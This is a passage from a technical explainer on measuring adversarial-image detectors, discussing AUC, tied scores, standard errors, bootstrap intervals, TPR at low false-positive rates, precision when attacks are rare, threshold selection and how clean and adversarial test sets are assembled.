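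A pair with tied scores counts as half correct. If the adversarial image at 0.5 had scored 0.4 instead, it would have tied with a clean one, and the AUC would be 12.5/16, or about 0.781. The threshold passes both images at once, so the curve runs diagonally and the column under it becomes a trapezoid. *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics* gives the same rule for models of where species live. Code that sorts tied images arbitrarily and passes them one at a time would wrongly return 13/16 with the adversarial image first and 12/16 with the clean image first.

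Ties matter most when a score takes few values. Hanley and McNeil got an area of 0.893 from one reader's ratings of 109 brain scans on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 0.911 under a smooth curve fitted to those ratings. Rounding can also produce ties in a neural network's scores. Many supervised detectors end in a sigmoid, which maps the network's last output to the range from 0 to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid returns exactly 1 for any input above about 17, so images with inputs above that value get the same score. Computing the AUC from the value before the sigmoid preserves their order.

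### What the AUC ignores

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. It stays the same if the top score in the example rises from 0.8 to 0.99, or if every score is replaced with its square or its logarithm. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) lists this invariance among the properties that made the measure popular. Because of the invariance, the AUC cannot show whether a detector is calibrated, that is, whether 90% of the images it scores at 0.9 are adversarial. It also cannot show whether the operator has chosen a sensible threshold.

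Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021), in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, report an extreme case of high AUC with low accuracy. They trained a detector on FGSM images and tested it on weak PGD images. The AUC was 0.999, but the accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was 0.504, close to chance on their half-clean, half-adversarial test set, because the detector scored nearly every image below 0.5. The AUC was still high because it depends only on the order of the scores. About 99% of the clean images scored no more than 0.001, and over 99% of the missed adversarial images scored more than that, so a threshold of 0.001 would have separated them almost perfectly. Sterneck and colleagues found that threshold by looking at the test scores, which an operator could not do, so the accuracy of 0.504 still describes the detector as it stood.

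Changing the scale of the scores does not change the AUC only if every image gets the same change. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, built a separate detector for each class that the classifier can predict and evaluated the whole system with one threshold, so the detectors' scores must be on the same scale. Suppose one class has a clean image at 1 and an adversarial one at 2, while another has a clean image at 3 and an adversarial one at 4. Each class has an AUC of 1, but pooling the images gives only three correct pairs out of four, or 0.75. An evaluator therefore needs to state whether a table contains the average of the class AUCs or the AUC of the pooled scores.

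The AUC also ignores the ratio of adversarial to clean images, because the TPR uses only adversarial images and the FPR only clean ones. If ten copies replace each clean image in the example, 130 of 160 pairs are correct and the AUC is still 0.8125. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.7, however, rises from 75% (six of eight images) to 95% (42 of 44). Ignoring the ratio makes AUCs comparable between test sets with different mixtures, but in deployment, where attacks may be rare, the mixture largely determines how many of the alarms are false. Hanley and McNeil describe the area as a measure of intrinsic discrimination, with the real mixture and the consequences of each kind of error to be considered separately.

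### An AUC of 0.5, and values below it

A score unrelated to whether an image is adversarial has an expected AUC of 0.5, but an AUC of 0.5 does not imply that the score is unrelated. If two clean images score 0.4 and 0.6 and two adversarial ones score 0.1 and 0.9, the AUC is 0.5, yet each score's distance from 0.5 separates the groups perfectly. A histogram of the two sets of scores would show this.

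An AUC of exactly 0.500 often occurs because the detector gives almost every image the same score. In one table of 25 results on CIFAR-10, Sterneck and colleagues report 0.500 five times. With 10,000 images on each side, as in their test sets, the AUC of a random score would round to 0.500 only about one time in ten, so tied scores are the likelier explanation. Counting the distinct scores would show whether this is the cause.

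When the AUC is below 0.5, the score tends to rank clean images above adversarial ones. *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data* notes that reversing a score changes its AUC to 1 − AUC. A score with an AUC of 0 therefore separates the two classes as well as one with an AUC of 1, but ranks them in the opposite order.

Sterneck and colleagues call a detector with an AUC of 0 "entirely inaccurate". This is fair as a description of its rankings, since every pair is wrong, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the score is uninformative. Their own discussion of CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, comes close to this reading. They attacked one network with PGD images made on another, got AUCs of 0.364, 0.252, 0 and 0 at four attack settings, and concluded that the detector cannot distinguish clean images from adversarial ones. In the two cases with an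 AUC of 0, the detector separated them perfectly, but it gave the clean images the higher scores.

Reversing the detector's score would fix its results on the transferred images but ruin them on PGD images made with the protected network's own gradient, where a detector trained with the same settings had AUCs of at least 0.999. An operator does not know in advance which kind will arrive. An AUC near 0 is a reason to check the code for a sign error first and, if there is none, to report that the score changes direction between attacks.

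Reversing a score after seeing the test labels also inflates the result. The cancer paper suggests taking the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC as a variable's performance, which makes sense for a gene whose direction of effect nobody knows beforehand. Under this rule, a useless detector score would average above 0.5 by chance, at about 0.52 with 200 images in each class and about 0.57 with 20.

Software can choose the score direction without the user noticing. *Build a ROC curve*, a help page for the R package pROC, describes a default setting that compares the medians of the two groups and picks the direction accordingly. According to pROC's *Frequently asked questions*, users who randomise their data under this setting should expect an AUC above 0.5 on average. Setting the direction explicitly avoids this, with clean images as controls, adversarial images as cases and higher scores for cases.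 The direction should come from the reasoning behind the score or from validation images not used in the test.

### Yes-or-no decisions in place of scores

A common mistake is to compute the AUC from the detector's decisions instead of its scores. In the Python library scikit-learn, for instance, this happens when someone passes the output of a model's predict function to the AUC function. The program runs normally, because 0 and 1 are valid scores, but it produces a curve with a single point between the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). *Polychotomization of continuous variables in regression models* works out the area under the two straight segments, which simplifies to

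area = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2.

An AUC computed from the decisions at a single threshold is the average of the share of adversarial images caught and the share of clean images let through. In the eight-image example, a threshold of 0.5 gives (0.75 + 1 − 0.25)/2 = 0.75, and no other threshold does better, although the scores have an AUC of 0.8125. The gap is far larger for the detector of Sterneck and colleagues that had an accuracy of 0.504 on a balanced test set, where the formula gives 0.504 but the scores gave an AUC of 0.999.

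An AUC computed from yes-or-no decisions is still a correct pair count, with half a point for every pair in which the detector makes the same decision about both images. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, nevertheless considers it potentially misleading, because a binary predictor has only one threshold and the straight lines on either side of it are interpolation. The objection is convincing for detectors, because readers expect an AUC to summarize many thresholds and this one describes a single threshold. If a method produces only decisions, its TPR and FPR tell the reader more than the area does. A curve with one corner, or an AUC that equals the accuracy on a balanced test set, is a sign that the AUC was computed from decisions instead of scores.

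### How far apart the scores are

A simple model gives the AUC a sense of scale. Let the clean scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the adversarial scores one with mean d and the same standard deviation. The difference between a random adversarial score and a random clean one is then normal with mean d and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

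AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Separation d, in standard deviations | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.760 |
| 2 | 0.921 |
| 3 | 0.983 |

The first standard deviation of separation adds 0.26 to the AUC and the third adds only 0.06, so a small difference in AUC near 1 can reflect a large difference in separation. For example, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a separation of d = 2.33 standard deviations, and an AUC of 0.99 to d = 3.29.

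Real scores may not be normal. Because increasing transformations of the scores don't change the AUC, the model still holds if one of them makes both groups normal with equal spread, but often none does. Hanley and McNeil note that ratings by human readers fit normal curves reasonably well, whereas scores calculated by a regression equation may not. A detector could also reach an AUC of 0.95 by scoring 90% of adversarial images above every clean one and giving the remaining 10% the same distribution of scores as clean images. This mixture has the same AUC as the normal model but a different true positive rate at low false positive rates.

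### The standard error

An AUC from a finite test set would come out differently with other images. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for its standard error. With A for the AUC,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊n₋).

Q₁ is the chance that two random adversarial images both score above one random clean image, and Q₂ the chance that one random adversarial image scores above two random clean ones. Both depend on the shape of the distributions, but only weakly once A is fixed. Hanley and McNeil therefore propose values from an exponential model, which gives slightly cautious errors for areas of 0.8 or more:

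Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

For A = 0.95, Q₁ is 0.9048, Q₂ is 0.9256 and A² is 0.9025. With 1,000 images on each side,

SE² = [0.0475 + 999 × 0.0023 + 999 × 0.0231] / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.0000254,

so the standard error is about 0.005, and a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from 0.94 to 0.96. With 200 images on each side the standard error is about 0.011, and the interval runs from 0.93 to 0.97. Halving the error takes four times as many images.

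The formula needs the Q₁ and Q₂ terms because the pairs share images. A thousand images in each class make a million pairs, but each image appears in a thousand of them. Treating the pairs as a million independent trials would give a standard error of 0.0002, over 20 times too small.

Osakabe and colleagues tested two detectors on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 clean images and 2,000 FGSM images at ε = 8/255. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues had an AUC of 0.994, and their own, which compares an ordinary classifier with a hardened one, had an AUC of 0.805. The formula gives standard errors of about 0.001 and 0.007, so the choice of test images cannot plausibly explain a gap of 0.189. That choice could explain many of the third-decimal gaps that detection papers use to rank methods. A later section covers proper tests between two detectors.

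The formula is less reliable when the AUC is near 1, because the estimates spread further downwards than upwards. With 50 clean and 50 adversarial images, a symmetric interval around an AUC of 0.994 would extend past 1. At an AUC of 1, the formula gives a standard error of 0, which cannot be right for a finite sample. Even if all 200 adversarial images in a test score above the highest-scoring clean image, up to about 1.5% of adversarial images in general could still fall below that score, at 95% confidence.

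Other methods estimate the standard error from the scores themselves. Stata's *roctab* uses one by DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson by default and offers the Hanley-McNeil formula as an option. The DeLong method calculates the share of clean images that each adversarial image outscores, and the share of adversarial images that outscore each clean image. It then divides the variance of each set of shares by the number of images in the set, adds the two results and takes the square root. For the eight-image example this gives a standard error of 0.17, so the AUC of 0.81 is a very imprecise estimate.

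### Resampling images and retraining detectors

In this form, both methods treat the clean and adversarial images as independent samples. In most detection tests they are not independent, because each adversarial image is a slightly altered copy of a clean image in the same test. An unusual photograph will probably score high both before and after the attack, so it lowers the AUC as a clean image and raises it as an adversarial one. When these effects partly cancel, the formulas overstate the error. They would understate it if the attack tended to give high scores to images that had scored low before.

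The bootstrap can take the pairing into account. It treats the test set as a stand-in for all the images that the evaluator might have collected, and draws new test sets from it:

1. From the n source images, draw n at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each image drawn, take its clean score and the score of its adversarial copy together.
3. Compute the AUC of the resulting scores.
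4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the AUCs is the interval.

With the pairing described earlier (0.1 with 0.3, 0.2 with 0.5, 0.4 with 0.7, 0.6 with 0.8), one draw might contain the first image twice and the third and fourth once each. The clean scores are then 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, the adversarial scores are 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, and the AUC is 12/16 = 0.75.

If a source image has several adversarial copies, for example from different random starts, each draw of that image includes all of them. If the evaluator has dropped the copies that failed to fool the classifier, some source images contribute only a clean score, and the number of adversarial images varies from draw to draw. The default bootstrap in pROC resamples cases and controls separately, which keeps the number of each fixed but breaks the link between an image and its copy, so the evaluator has to write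 a short resampling loop for paired data. The bootstrap does not solve the problem at an AUC of 1, because every draw from perfectly separated scores also has an AUC of 1.

All of these intervals describe one trained detector on different test images. Retraining with different random starting weights and a different order of training images produces a different detector. Suppose five runs of the same method, tested on the same 1,000 source images and their copies, have AUCs of 0.92, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.98. Their standard deviation is 0.022, over four times the standard error of 0.005 from the choice of test images, and a larger test set would not reduce it. The interval for one finished detector is therefore enough to support a claim about that detector, but not about the training method, which requires the mean and spread of several runs.

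Dropout uncertainty and LID with random batches both involve chance, so scoring the same test set twice can give different AUCs, even without retraining. Feature squeezing does not vary between training runs or scorings.

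## What AUC hides about false alarms

An operator runs a detector at a single threshold and has to deal with the false alarms it raises there. The AUC averages over every threshold, so even a very precise AUC may give little information about performance at the one in use.

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, describes the AUC as the average TPR when every FPR from 0 to 100% counts equally, and doubts that equal weights suit any real problem. They clearly don't suit detectors, because half the weight falls on FPRs above 50%, where the detector would flag more than half of all clean images. The range from 0 to 1%, where many operators would want to work, has a hundredth of the weight, so catching every attack in that range instead of none changes the AUC by only 0.01.

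In the previous section's normal model, adversarial scores average d standard deviations above clean ones. In that model, 1% of clean images score above 2.326, so the TPR at 1% FPR is Φ(d − 2.326). For d = 2 this is Φ(−0.326), or about 37%, and for d = 3 it is Φ(0.674), or about 75%.

| Separation d | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.921 | 64% | 37% | 14% |
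| 3 | 0.983 | 91% | 75% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

A detector with an AUC of 0.921 therefore misses almost two thirds of attacks at 1% FPR, even if its scores follow the model exactly.

If the scores can have any distribution, the AUC says even less. Let t be the TPR at 1% FPR. An ROC curve never falls, so it is at most t to the left of that point and at least t to the right. This gives

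0.99t ≤ AUC ≤ 0.01t + 0.99.

An AUC of 0.95 satisfies both inequalities for any t from 0 to 0.96. Only an AUC above 0.99 guarantees any detection at 1% FPR, and an AUC of 0.995 guarantees a TPR of at least 50% there. At 0.1% FPR, guaranteeing any detection requires an AUC above 0.999.

### When ROC curves cross

The previous section described a detector with an AUC of 0.95, here called the patchy detector, that separates 90% of adversarial images perfectly and the other 10% not at all. A real detector could behave like this if it relied on an artefact that most, but not all, attacked images have. Its TPR at 1% FPR is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 90%. A detector that follows the normal model with d = 3 has a higher AUC, 0.983, but catches only 75% of attacks at 1% FPR. The two ROC curves cross at an FPR of about 4.5%, so an operator who can't tolerate that many false alarms should choose the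 patchy detector, despite its lower AUC.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated two classifiers that both have an AUC of 0.8. In the first, the negatives' scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and the positives' scores are concentrated near 1. In the second, the positives' scores are uniform and the negatives' scores are concentrated near 0. With the distributions they used, the TPR at an FPR of p is 1 − (1 − p)⁴ for the first and p^¼ for the second. At 1% FPR, the first therefore has a TPR of 4% and the second 32%, despite their equal AUCs.

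Hand expects ROC curves to cross often, because people mostly compare classifiers of similar quality. He cites a study of several classifiers in which only one of the ten datasets had a classifier that was best at every FPR.

### Measures that answer the operator's question

| Measure | Definition | What the evaluator has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| TPR at a fixed low FPR | Share of attacks caught when, say, 1% of clean images raise an alarm | A tolerable FPR and many clean images |
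| FPR at 95% TPR | Share of clean images flagged when the detector catches 95% of attacks | Adversarial images like those expected in use |
| Partial AUC | Area under the ROC curve up to a chosen FPR | The upper limit |
| Precision–recall curve | Share of alarms that are real (precision) against share of attacks caught (recall, another name for TPR) | The share of inputs that will be adversarial |

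TPR at a fixed FPR suits an operator who can handle only a limited number of false alarms, such as a team that can check 50 flagged images a day. FPR at 95% TPR suits an operator who must catch nearly every attack and wants to know what share of clean images will be flagged as a result. The two metrics can rank detectors differently. At 95% TPR, the normal detector with d = 3 flags 8.8% of clean images. The patchy detector flags 50%, because it gives some adversarial images the same scores as clean ones, and a threshold that catches half of those also flags half of the clean images.

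FPR at 95% TPR also depends on which class counts as positive. Yin and colleagues count clean images as positives, so for them a 95% TPR means that the detector accepts 95% of clean images, and the FPR is the share of adversarial images it lets through. Under that convention, the patchy detector's FPR at 95% TPR is 9.5% instead of 50%. Its AUC is 0.95 either way, so readers can't tell from a paper's AUC which convention it uses.

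The partial AUC still averages over FPRs, but leaves out those that nobody would accept. Hand traces such restricted areas to McClish (1989) and to Dodd and Pepe (2003). Up to 1% FPR, the largest possible area is 0.01. The normal detector with d = 3 has an area of about 0.0063 and the patchy one 0.0090, so their average TPRs are 63% and 90%. pROC reports the raw area by default, while scikit-learn rescales it so that a random score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The rescaling turns the normal detector's 0.0063 into 0.81, which a reader could mistake for an ordinary AUC.

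Older results are hard to compare because they use different measures. A table in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) lists accuracy for the detector of Metzen and colleagues, AUC for that of Feinman and colleagues, and a TPR of 84.5% at 5% FPR for feature squeezing on CIFAR-10. By the same reasoning as before, the feature squeezing result fits any AUC from 0.80 to 0.99. A point near the top left corner of the ROC plot narrows that range. For example, the table lists another detector with 99.1% TPR at 0.2% FPR on one kind of PGD image, which requires an AUC of at least 0.989.

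### How many clean images a low rate needs

A detector with a true FPR of 0.1% should raise about 10 false alarms on 10,000 clean images, the size of the full CIFAR-10 test set. Counts of rare events vary by roughly their square root, so the standard error is about 3 alarms, or 0.03 percentage points. If the evaluator observes 10 alarms, a 95% interval for the true FPR runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the rate takes about 100 expected alarms, which means 100,000 clean images at an FPR of 0.1% or 10,000 at 1%.

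Zero false alarms can be weak evidence of a low FPR. With n clean images and no alarms, the 95% upper limit on the FPR is about 3/n, so a claim that the rate is below 0.1% needs about 3,000 clean images without an alarm. On a test set of 500 images, like the ImageNet subset of Metzen and colleagues, the limit is 0.6%. Extra adversarial images don't lower the limit, since the FPR depends only on clean ones.

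### Rare attacks and precision

Suppose a service receives one million images, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%. It catches 95 of the attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean images, which is 9,999 false alarms. The precision is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%,

so someone who investigates the alarms will find about one attack in every 106. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of 99%.

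For half of the alarms to be real while the detector still catches 95 attacks, there can be only 95 false alarms. That is an FPR of 0.0095%, or one clean image in about 10,500. Measuring a rate that low to within a tenth of its value would take about a million clean images, far more than the usual image benchmarks contain.

If π is the share of inputs that are adversarial,

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

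An evaluator can use this to convert results from a balanced test set to any expected mixture. However, π is hard to estimate because an attacker decides how many adversarial images to send and may send none for a year. Publishing the TPR and FPR is therefore more useful than publishing the precision alone, because readers can then put in their own π.

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that the precision–recall curve should replace the ROC curve when negatives greatly outnumber positives. At one threshold, the classifier in their example that performs worse at low FPRs finds 500 of 1,000 positives with an FPR of 16%. With 1,000 negatives, that means 160 false alarms and a precision of 76%, but with 10,000 negatives it means 1,600 false alarms and a precision of 24%. The point on the ROC curve is the same in both cases. A random score has a precision equal to the share of positives, so the baseline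 of a precision–recall plot also depends on the class balance. It is 0.5 for a balanced test set and 0.0001 for the million images above. Joining points with straight lines is correct on an ROC plot but not on a precision–recall plot.

They also tested programs that search for the genes of microRNAs (small regulatory molecules) on a worm genome, with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the highest ROC area, 0.886 against 0.772 for MiRFinder, but MiRFinder had the higher precision–recall area, 0.106 against 0.054. Someone with time to check only the top candidates might well prefer MiRFinder.

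Others reject the general advice. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, consider it a misinterpretation of how the two plots differ. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that the two areas differ in how they weight errors at different scores. Correcting any misordered adjacent pair raises the ROC area by the same amount, but raises the precision–recall area more if the pair has high scores.

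In the eight-image example from the previous section, the images ranked from highest score to lowest are adversarial, adversarial, clean, adversarial, clean, adversarial, clean, clean. Swapping the third and fourth raises the AUC from 0.8125 to 0.875, and so does swapping the fifth and sixth. Average precision, a common estimate of the area under the precision–recall curve, is the mean of the precisions at each adversarial image, here (1 + 1 + 3/4 + 4/6)/4, or 0.854. The first swap raises it to 0.917, and the second raises it only to 0.888.

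McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUC and the precision–recall area should depend on which mistakes do more harm, whatever the class balance. When false alarms do far more harm than misses, errors at high scores matter most, which is a reason to use the precision–recall area. But using it can also favour improvements in groups where positives are more common. In one of their simulations, 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive, and repeatedly choosing changes that raised the overall precision–recall area lowered the AUC within the group with fewer positives. A detector chosen this way could get better on the kinds of image that attackers use most and worse on the others.

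For an operator with a fixed limit on false alarms, TPR at that limit seems the better choice. It measures performance at the false alarm rate the operator will use and doesn't depend on a guess about π.

### Setting the threshold

Many evaluations choose the threshold on the test images, for example by taking the score that exactly 1% of the clean ones exceed. The reported FPR is then 1% by construction and doesn't measure the FPR on new images. If the threshold is the tenth-highest of 1,000 clean scores, the true FPR could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%, depending on which images were in the set. Choosing the threshold with the highest test accuracy is worse, because it also uses the adversarial labels, which an operator would not have.

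A sounder procedure uses clean images that played no part in training the classifier or the detector:

1. Set some of them aside for the threshold and keep the rest for testing.
2. Find the score that 1% of the first group exceed, and fix the threshold there.
3. Apply that threshold to the clean test images and report the FPR, whatever it turns out to be.
4. Apply it to adversarial versions of the test images and report the TPR.

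A fixed threshold can still fail on a different dataset while the AUC stays the same. For example, in the normal model with d = 3 and a threshold of 2.326, images from a noisier camera might score 1 higher, both before and after an attack. The order of the scores is unchanged, so the AUC is still 0.983, but the FPR rises from 1% to 9.2%. If the new images score 1 lower instead, the FPR falls to 0.04% and the TPR drops from 75% to 37%. Resetting the threshold with clean images from the new source corrects this.

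Recalibrating on clean images doesn't help when the attack changes, because the clean scores stay the same. Suppose one attack's scores follow the normal model with d = 2.33 and another's follow the patchy pattern. Both give an AUC of 0.95, but at 1% FPR the detector catches 50% of the first attack's images and 90% of the second's. A threshold can do even worse on an attack absent from training, as the 0.5 threshold of Sterneck and colleagues did on weak PGD images.

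### The case for AUC

Besides the range of FPRs, Hand objects to how AUC weighs missed attacks against false alarms. If a missed attack has loss c and a false alarm has loss 1 − c, then for each value of c some threshold gives the lowest total loss. Averaging these lowest losses over the plausible values of c gives a summary of the detector. Hand shows that the AUC corresponds to such an average, but with weights on c that depend on the detector's own scores. Comparing two detectors by AUC therefore means using different assumptions for each about how bad a missed attack is, although that should depend only on the application. His alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. On a credit-scoring dataset, it reversed the ranking of two classifiers with AUCs of 0.567 and 0.591, giving them H values of 0.038 and 0.035.

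Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the problem comes from assuming that users always find the best threshold. The best threshold on validation data may not be the best on test data. They suppose that the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen image and that every c is equally likely. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, the expected cost on their scale is then (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4, so a higher AUC always means a lower cost. This answers the charge of incoherence, but it gives an operator with a limit on false alarms no reason to rely on the AUC, because that operator doesn't pick thresholds at random. The AUC also keeps its meaning as the chance of ranking a pair correctly, and Flach and colleagues point out that this meaning is the same for every classifier.

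The AUC is most useful when nobody yet knows where the detector will run. McDermott and colleagues make this argument about comparing methods in general, because when we don't know the deployment or how serious each kind of error is, we have no reason to care more about one ranking mistake than another. Hand himself counts it as a merit that the AUC requires no choices from the user, so two researchers with the same scores get the same AUC.

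AUC is also steadier. Yin and colleagues chose it for their detectors partly because they found it "more stable and reliable" than rates that need a threshold, and the normal model supports this. With 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial images and d = 3, the standard error is about 0.003 for the AUC and 0.04 for the TPR at 1% FPR. The TPR's error is larger mostly because the threshold depends on a handful of clean images. But the TPR also varies over a wider range, so it is fairer to compare how well each measure separates two detectors. If one detector has d = 2 and the other d = 3, and each has its own test set of this size, the gap is about nine standard errors in AUC and about six in TPR.

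If a test set has only 200 clean images, an FPR of 1% allows two false alarms, so one odd photograph that scores among the highest can move the threshold and change the TPR by many percentage points. The same photograph can change the AUC by at most 1/200, or 0.005.

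## Assembling the clean and adversarial test images

The AUC and the TPR at a fixed FPR both depend on which images the evaluator puts in the test set. Against the same attack, a detector can have an AUC of 0.74 on one defensible test set and 0.95 on another, because FGSM often fails to fool the classifier and evaluators disagree about what to do with the failures.

### Clean images

Some evaluators use every clean test image, while others use only those the classifier gets right. *PASA* (2024), which introduces a clean-only detector, draws 1,000 correctly classified test images at random, makes 1,000 adversarial images with each attack, and repeats the draw ten times. It makes sense to attack only correctly classified images because nobody needs to attack an image the classifier already gets wrong, and under the usual definition its perturbed copy is not an adversarial example.

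That reason doesn't apply to the negatives, because a detector in use receives every image, including clean ones that the classifier gets wrong. Many of these are probably unusual photographs, which detectors tend to score high, so leaving them out can make the FPR look lower than it will be in use.

Suppose a detector flags 1% of the clean images that the classifier gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Metzen and colleagues was right on 91.3% of clean test images. With that accuracy, the FPR over all clean images would be

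0.913 × 1% + 0.087 × 20% ≈ 2.7%.

Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021), in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, used a classifier with 69.2% accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The same detector would have an FPR of 6.9% in that case. An alarm on an unattacked image that the classifier got wrong is still a false alarm about an attack, though an operator might welcome it. It is therefore clearest to report the FPR both for all clean images and for only the correctly classified ones.

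### What counts as a successful attack

Papers use different rules to decide whether a perturbed image fooled the classifier. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) computes the success rate of an untargeted attack as the share of perturbed images whose predicted class differs from the true class. Kherchouche and colleagues instead compare the classifier's predictions before and after the attack.

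| Rule for success | Used by | What else it lets in |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after the attack | Qin and colleagues, Granese and colleagues | Images that were already wrong before the attack |
| Prediction changed | Kherchouche and colleagues | Images that the attack accidentally corrected |
| Right before, wrong after | Xu and colleagues, in their definition | Nothing |

The three rules nearly always give the same result for an MNIST classifier with 99.4% accuracy, but they could differ on almost a third of the images for the Tiny-ImageNet classifier. If an evaluator attacks only correctly classified images, all three rules identify the same successes.

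### Failed attacks and the mixture rule

When Metzen and colleagues tested against an attacker unaware of the detector, they made one perturbed copy of every test image and had the detector label all the originals and copies, including copies whose predicted class hadn't changed. Kherchouche and colleagues kept only the perturbed images whose predicted class had changed, along with their clean originals, and reported AUCs above 0.997 for FGSM, PGD and CW on three datasets. Metzen and colleagues reported accuracy, but even if both had used AUC, the results wouldn't be comparable because the test images were selected differently.

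The AUC is the share of clean-adversarial pairs that the detector ranks correctly. Each pair contains either a successful attack or a failed one. If s is the share of perturbed images that fooled the classifier, and both groups face the same clean images, then

AUC = s × AUC(successes) + (1 − s) × AUC(failures).

Suppose FGSM fools the classifier on 400 of 1,000 images, and the detector has an AUC of 0.95 on the successes and 0.60 on the failures. Pairing each adversarial image with each of 1,000 clean images gives 400,000 pairs that contain a success, of which the detector ranks 380,000 correctly, and 600,000 pairs that contain a failure, of which it ranks 360,000 correctly. It therefore ranks 740,000 of the million pairs correctly, for an overall AUC of 0.74.

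| Images counted as positives | Question the AUC answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All perturbed images | Can the detector tell that someone has applied FGSM? | 0.74 |
| Successes only | Can it pick out the attacks that fool the classifier? | 0.95 |
| Failures only | Can it pick out attempts that did no harm? | 0.60 |

An operator who wants to block clients after a few attempts needs the AUC over all perturbed images, or even the AUC for failed attacks alone, while one who only wants to avoid acting on wrong labels needs the AUC for successful attacks. Publishing the success rate and separate AUCs for successful and failed attacks serves both operators, because readers can calculate the overall AUC from these figures.

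A reader who has only the total AUC and the success rate often can't calculate the AUC on the successes. In the example, a total of 0.74 with 40% success is consistent with any AUC from 0.35 to 1 on the successes. The range is narrower when the attack rarely fails. With 90% success and a total of 0.95, the AUC on the successes must be at least 0.944.

The difference between the two AUCs also shows what the detector responds to. FGSM adds the same amount of noise whether or not it fools the classifier, so a detector that responds to the noise should score successful and failed attacks about equally. A detector that checks whether internal features match the predicted class may not flag a failed attack, because the image still resembles others of its class.

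The same rule holds for TPR at a fixed threshold, for positives from several attacks or values of ε, and for mixtures of clean images. If someone pools equal numbers of FGSM images at 2/255 and 16/255, the pooled AUC is the average of the AUCs at the two settings, and changing the proportions changes it.

An attacker who knows about the detector can evade it by leaving the image unchanged, which does no harm and should not be flagged. Metzen and colleagues therefore excluded failed attacks when testing informed attackers, though they kept them for attackers unaware of the detector.

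### Giving the classifier credit for resisting

An AUC computed on successful attacks doesn't depend directly on how many attacks succeeded. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) criticizes the standard ROC curve for not measuring how well a system resists attacks in the first place. For example, FGSM might fool system A's classifier 10% of the time and system B's 90% of the time. If A's detector catches 50% of the successful attacks and B's catches 90%, B's detector has the higher TPR, but 9% of all attacks get through system B, compared with 5% for system A.

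Qin and colleagues call this share the undetected rate, and *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019) calls a similar measure the joint success rate. It equals

success rate × (1 − TPR on the successes).

Qin and colleagues tested three MNIST classifiers, each with a detector based on reconstruction error and a threshold that flagged 5% of clean validation images. Untargeted FGSM fooled the classifiers on 11%, 64% and 85% of images, but all three undetected rates rounded to 0. CW fooled all three classifiers every time, with undetected rates of 19%, 28% and 63%. If an evaluator had kept only the successful FGSM images, the detectors would have been tested on different sets of images, one about eight times as large as another.

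The undetected rate measures the classifier and the detector together, so it's the right choice for comparing whole systems. When two detectors protect the same classifier against the same images, the success rate is the same for both, and the undetected rate gives the same ranking as the TPR. A badly coded attack can also produce a low undetected rate, so the success rate is essential in either case.

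### Pairing the clean and adversarial images

The easiest way to make the two classes alike in content is to use each source image twice, once clean and once perturbed. If the clean images were mostly ships and the adversarial ones mostly frogs, a detector could get a high AUC by recognising frogs. Metzen and colleagues shuffled the originals and their perturbed copies together, and their detector processed each image independently. Shuffling matters for any detector whose score for an image depends on the rest of its batch, as LID's does, because a batch that was entirely clean or entirely adversarial could reveal the class of its images.

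Dropping failures can upset this balance. The images that FGSM fools are not a random sample, since many of them probably lay close to a class boundary to begin with, and some detectors score such images high even when clean. In an extreme case, FGSM fools 40% of images, the detector gives every one of these a higher score than any of the others, and the attack doesn't change the scores at all. If the evaluator compares the successful adversarial images with all the clean images, 40% of the pairs are a toss-up and the detector wins the other 60%. The AUC is

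0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8,

although the detector hasn't responded to the attack at all. Keeping only the clean partners of the successful images, as Kherchouche and colleagues did, brings the AUC back to 0.5.

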